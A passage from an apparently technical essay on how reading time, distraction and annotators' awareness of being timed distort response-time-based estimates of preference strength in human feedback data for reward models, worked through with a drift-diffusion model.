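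Grouping texts by length removes only part of the variation in reading time. If one group contains pairs with 300 to 400 words in total and an annotator reads four words per second, reading takes between 75 and 100 seconds. With b = 1, decisions take 1 second on average when the annotator is indifferent and 0.33 seconds at a drift of 3. This difference of 0.67 seconds is less than the time it takes to read three more words. If annotators are much more cautious, with b = 3, an indifferent annotator takes 9 seconds on average to decide and one with a drift of 1 takes about 3 seconds. The difference is then about 6 seconds, the time it takes to read 24 words.

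An interface could reduce the problem by asking for the overall choice first and timing that answer separately. *ResponseRank* suggests testing datasets with simpler annotation procedures. Even with these changes, the recorded time would still include reading time.

#### Distraction

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* lists crowdworkers' varying attention as a limitation of its method. Even rare interruptions can greatly change mean response times. Suppose b = 1 and one response in 50 includes a 30-second interruption. This adds 0.6 seconds to the mean time for every pair, which shrinks estimates of strong preferences the most, as a constant delay does. The choice-to-time ratio falls from 3 to 1.07 for a drift of 3, but only from 0.2 to 0.12 for a drift of 0.2.

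Researchers can remove the longest interruptions without much harm. For the snack data, the bandit study followed Clithero and excluded responses faster than 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations above the mean, which left at least 167 of each person's 170 trials. In the running example, with b = 1.5 and v = 0.8, an upper limit of this kind would remove only about 0.2% of genuine decisions and raise the ratio by about 1%, but it would miss a two-second glance at a phone. The bandit study suggests using eye tracking to detect such lapses, but this would be expensive for a large group of annotators working at home.

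The order of response times is less sensitive to interruptions than the average response time is. In a group of two comparisons, an interruption of any length can at most reverse the order. But if interruptions are common, the order becomes nearly random, and the MultiPref results show that training on a random order can make a reward model worse.

#### Annotators who know they are being timed

People may also change their behaviour when they know that someone is recording their speed. None of the machine-learning studies above tests this, but the DDM suggests how it could distort estimates of preference strength. Suppose an annotator with a drift of 0.8 starts to hurry, and their boundary falls from 1.5 to 1. Their mean decision time drops from 1.56 to 0.83 seconds, and the share of choices for the better option drops from 92% to 83%. The choice-to-time ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.80, so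 the preference looks 50% stronger even though it has not changed.

If the annotator hurries equally on every comparison, all the ratios rise by the same factor, so the relative preference strengths stay the same. If they start to hurry halfway through a session, their later preferences look stronger than their earlier ones. *ResponseRank* suggests grouping comparisons by session, among other factors, which would help only if speed is stable within each session.

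Annotators might also slow down on purpose. If a company treats very fast choices as a sign of carelessness, an annotator who sees at once which answer is better has a reason to wait before clicking. The delay would be longest, relative to decision time, for the strongest preferences, so it would hide the differences in preference strength that response times are used to measure.
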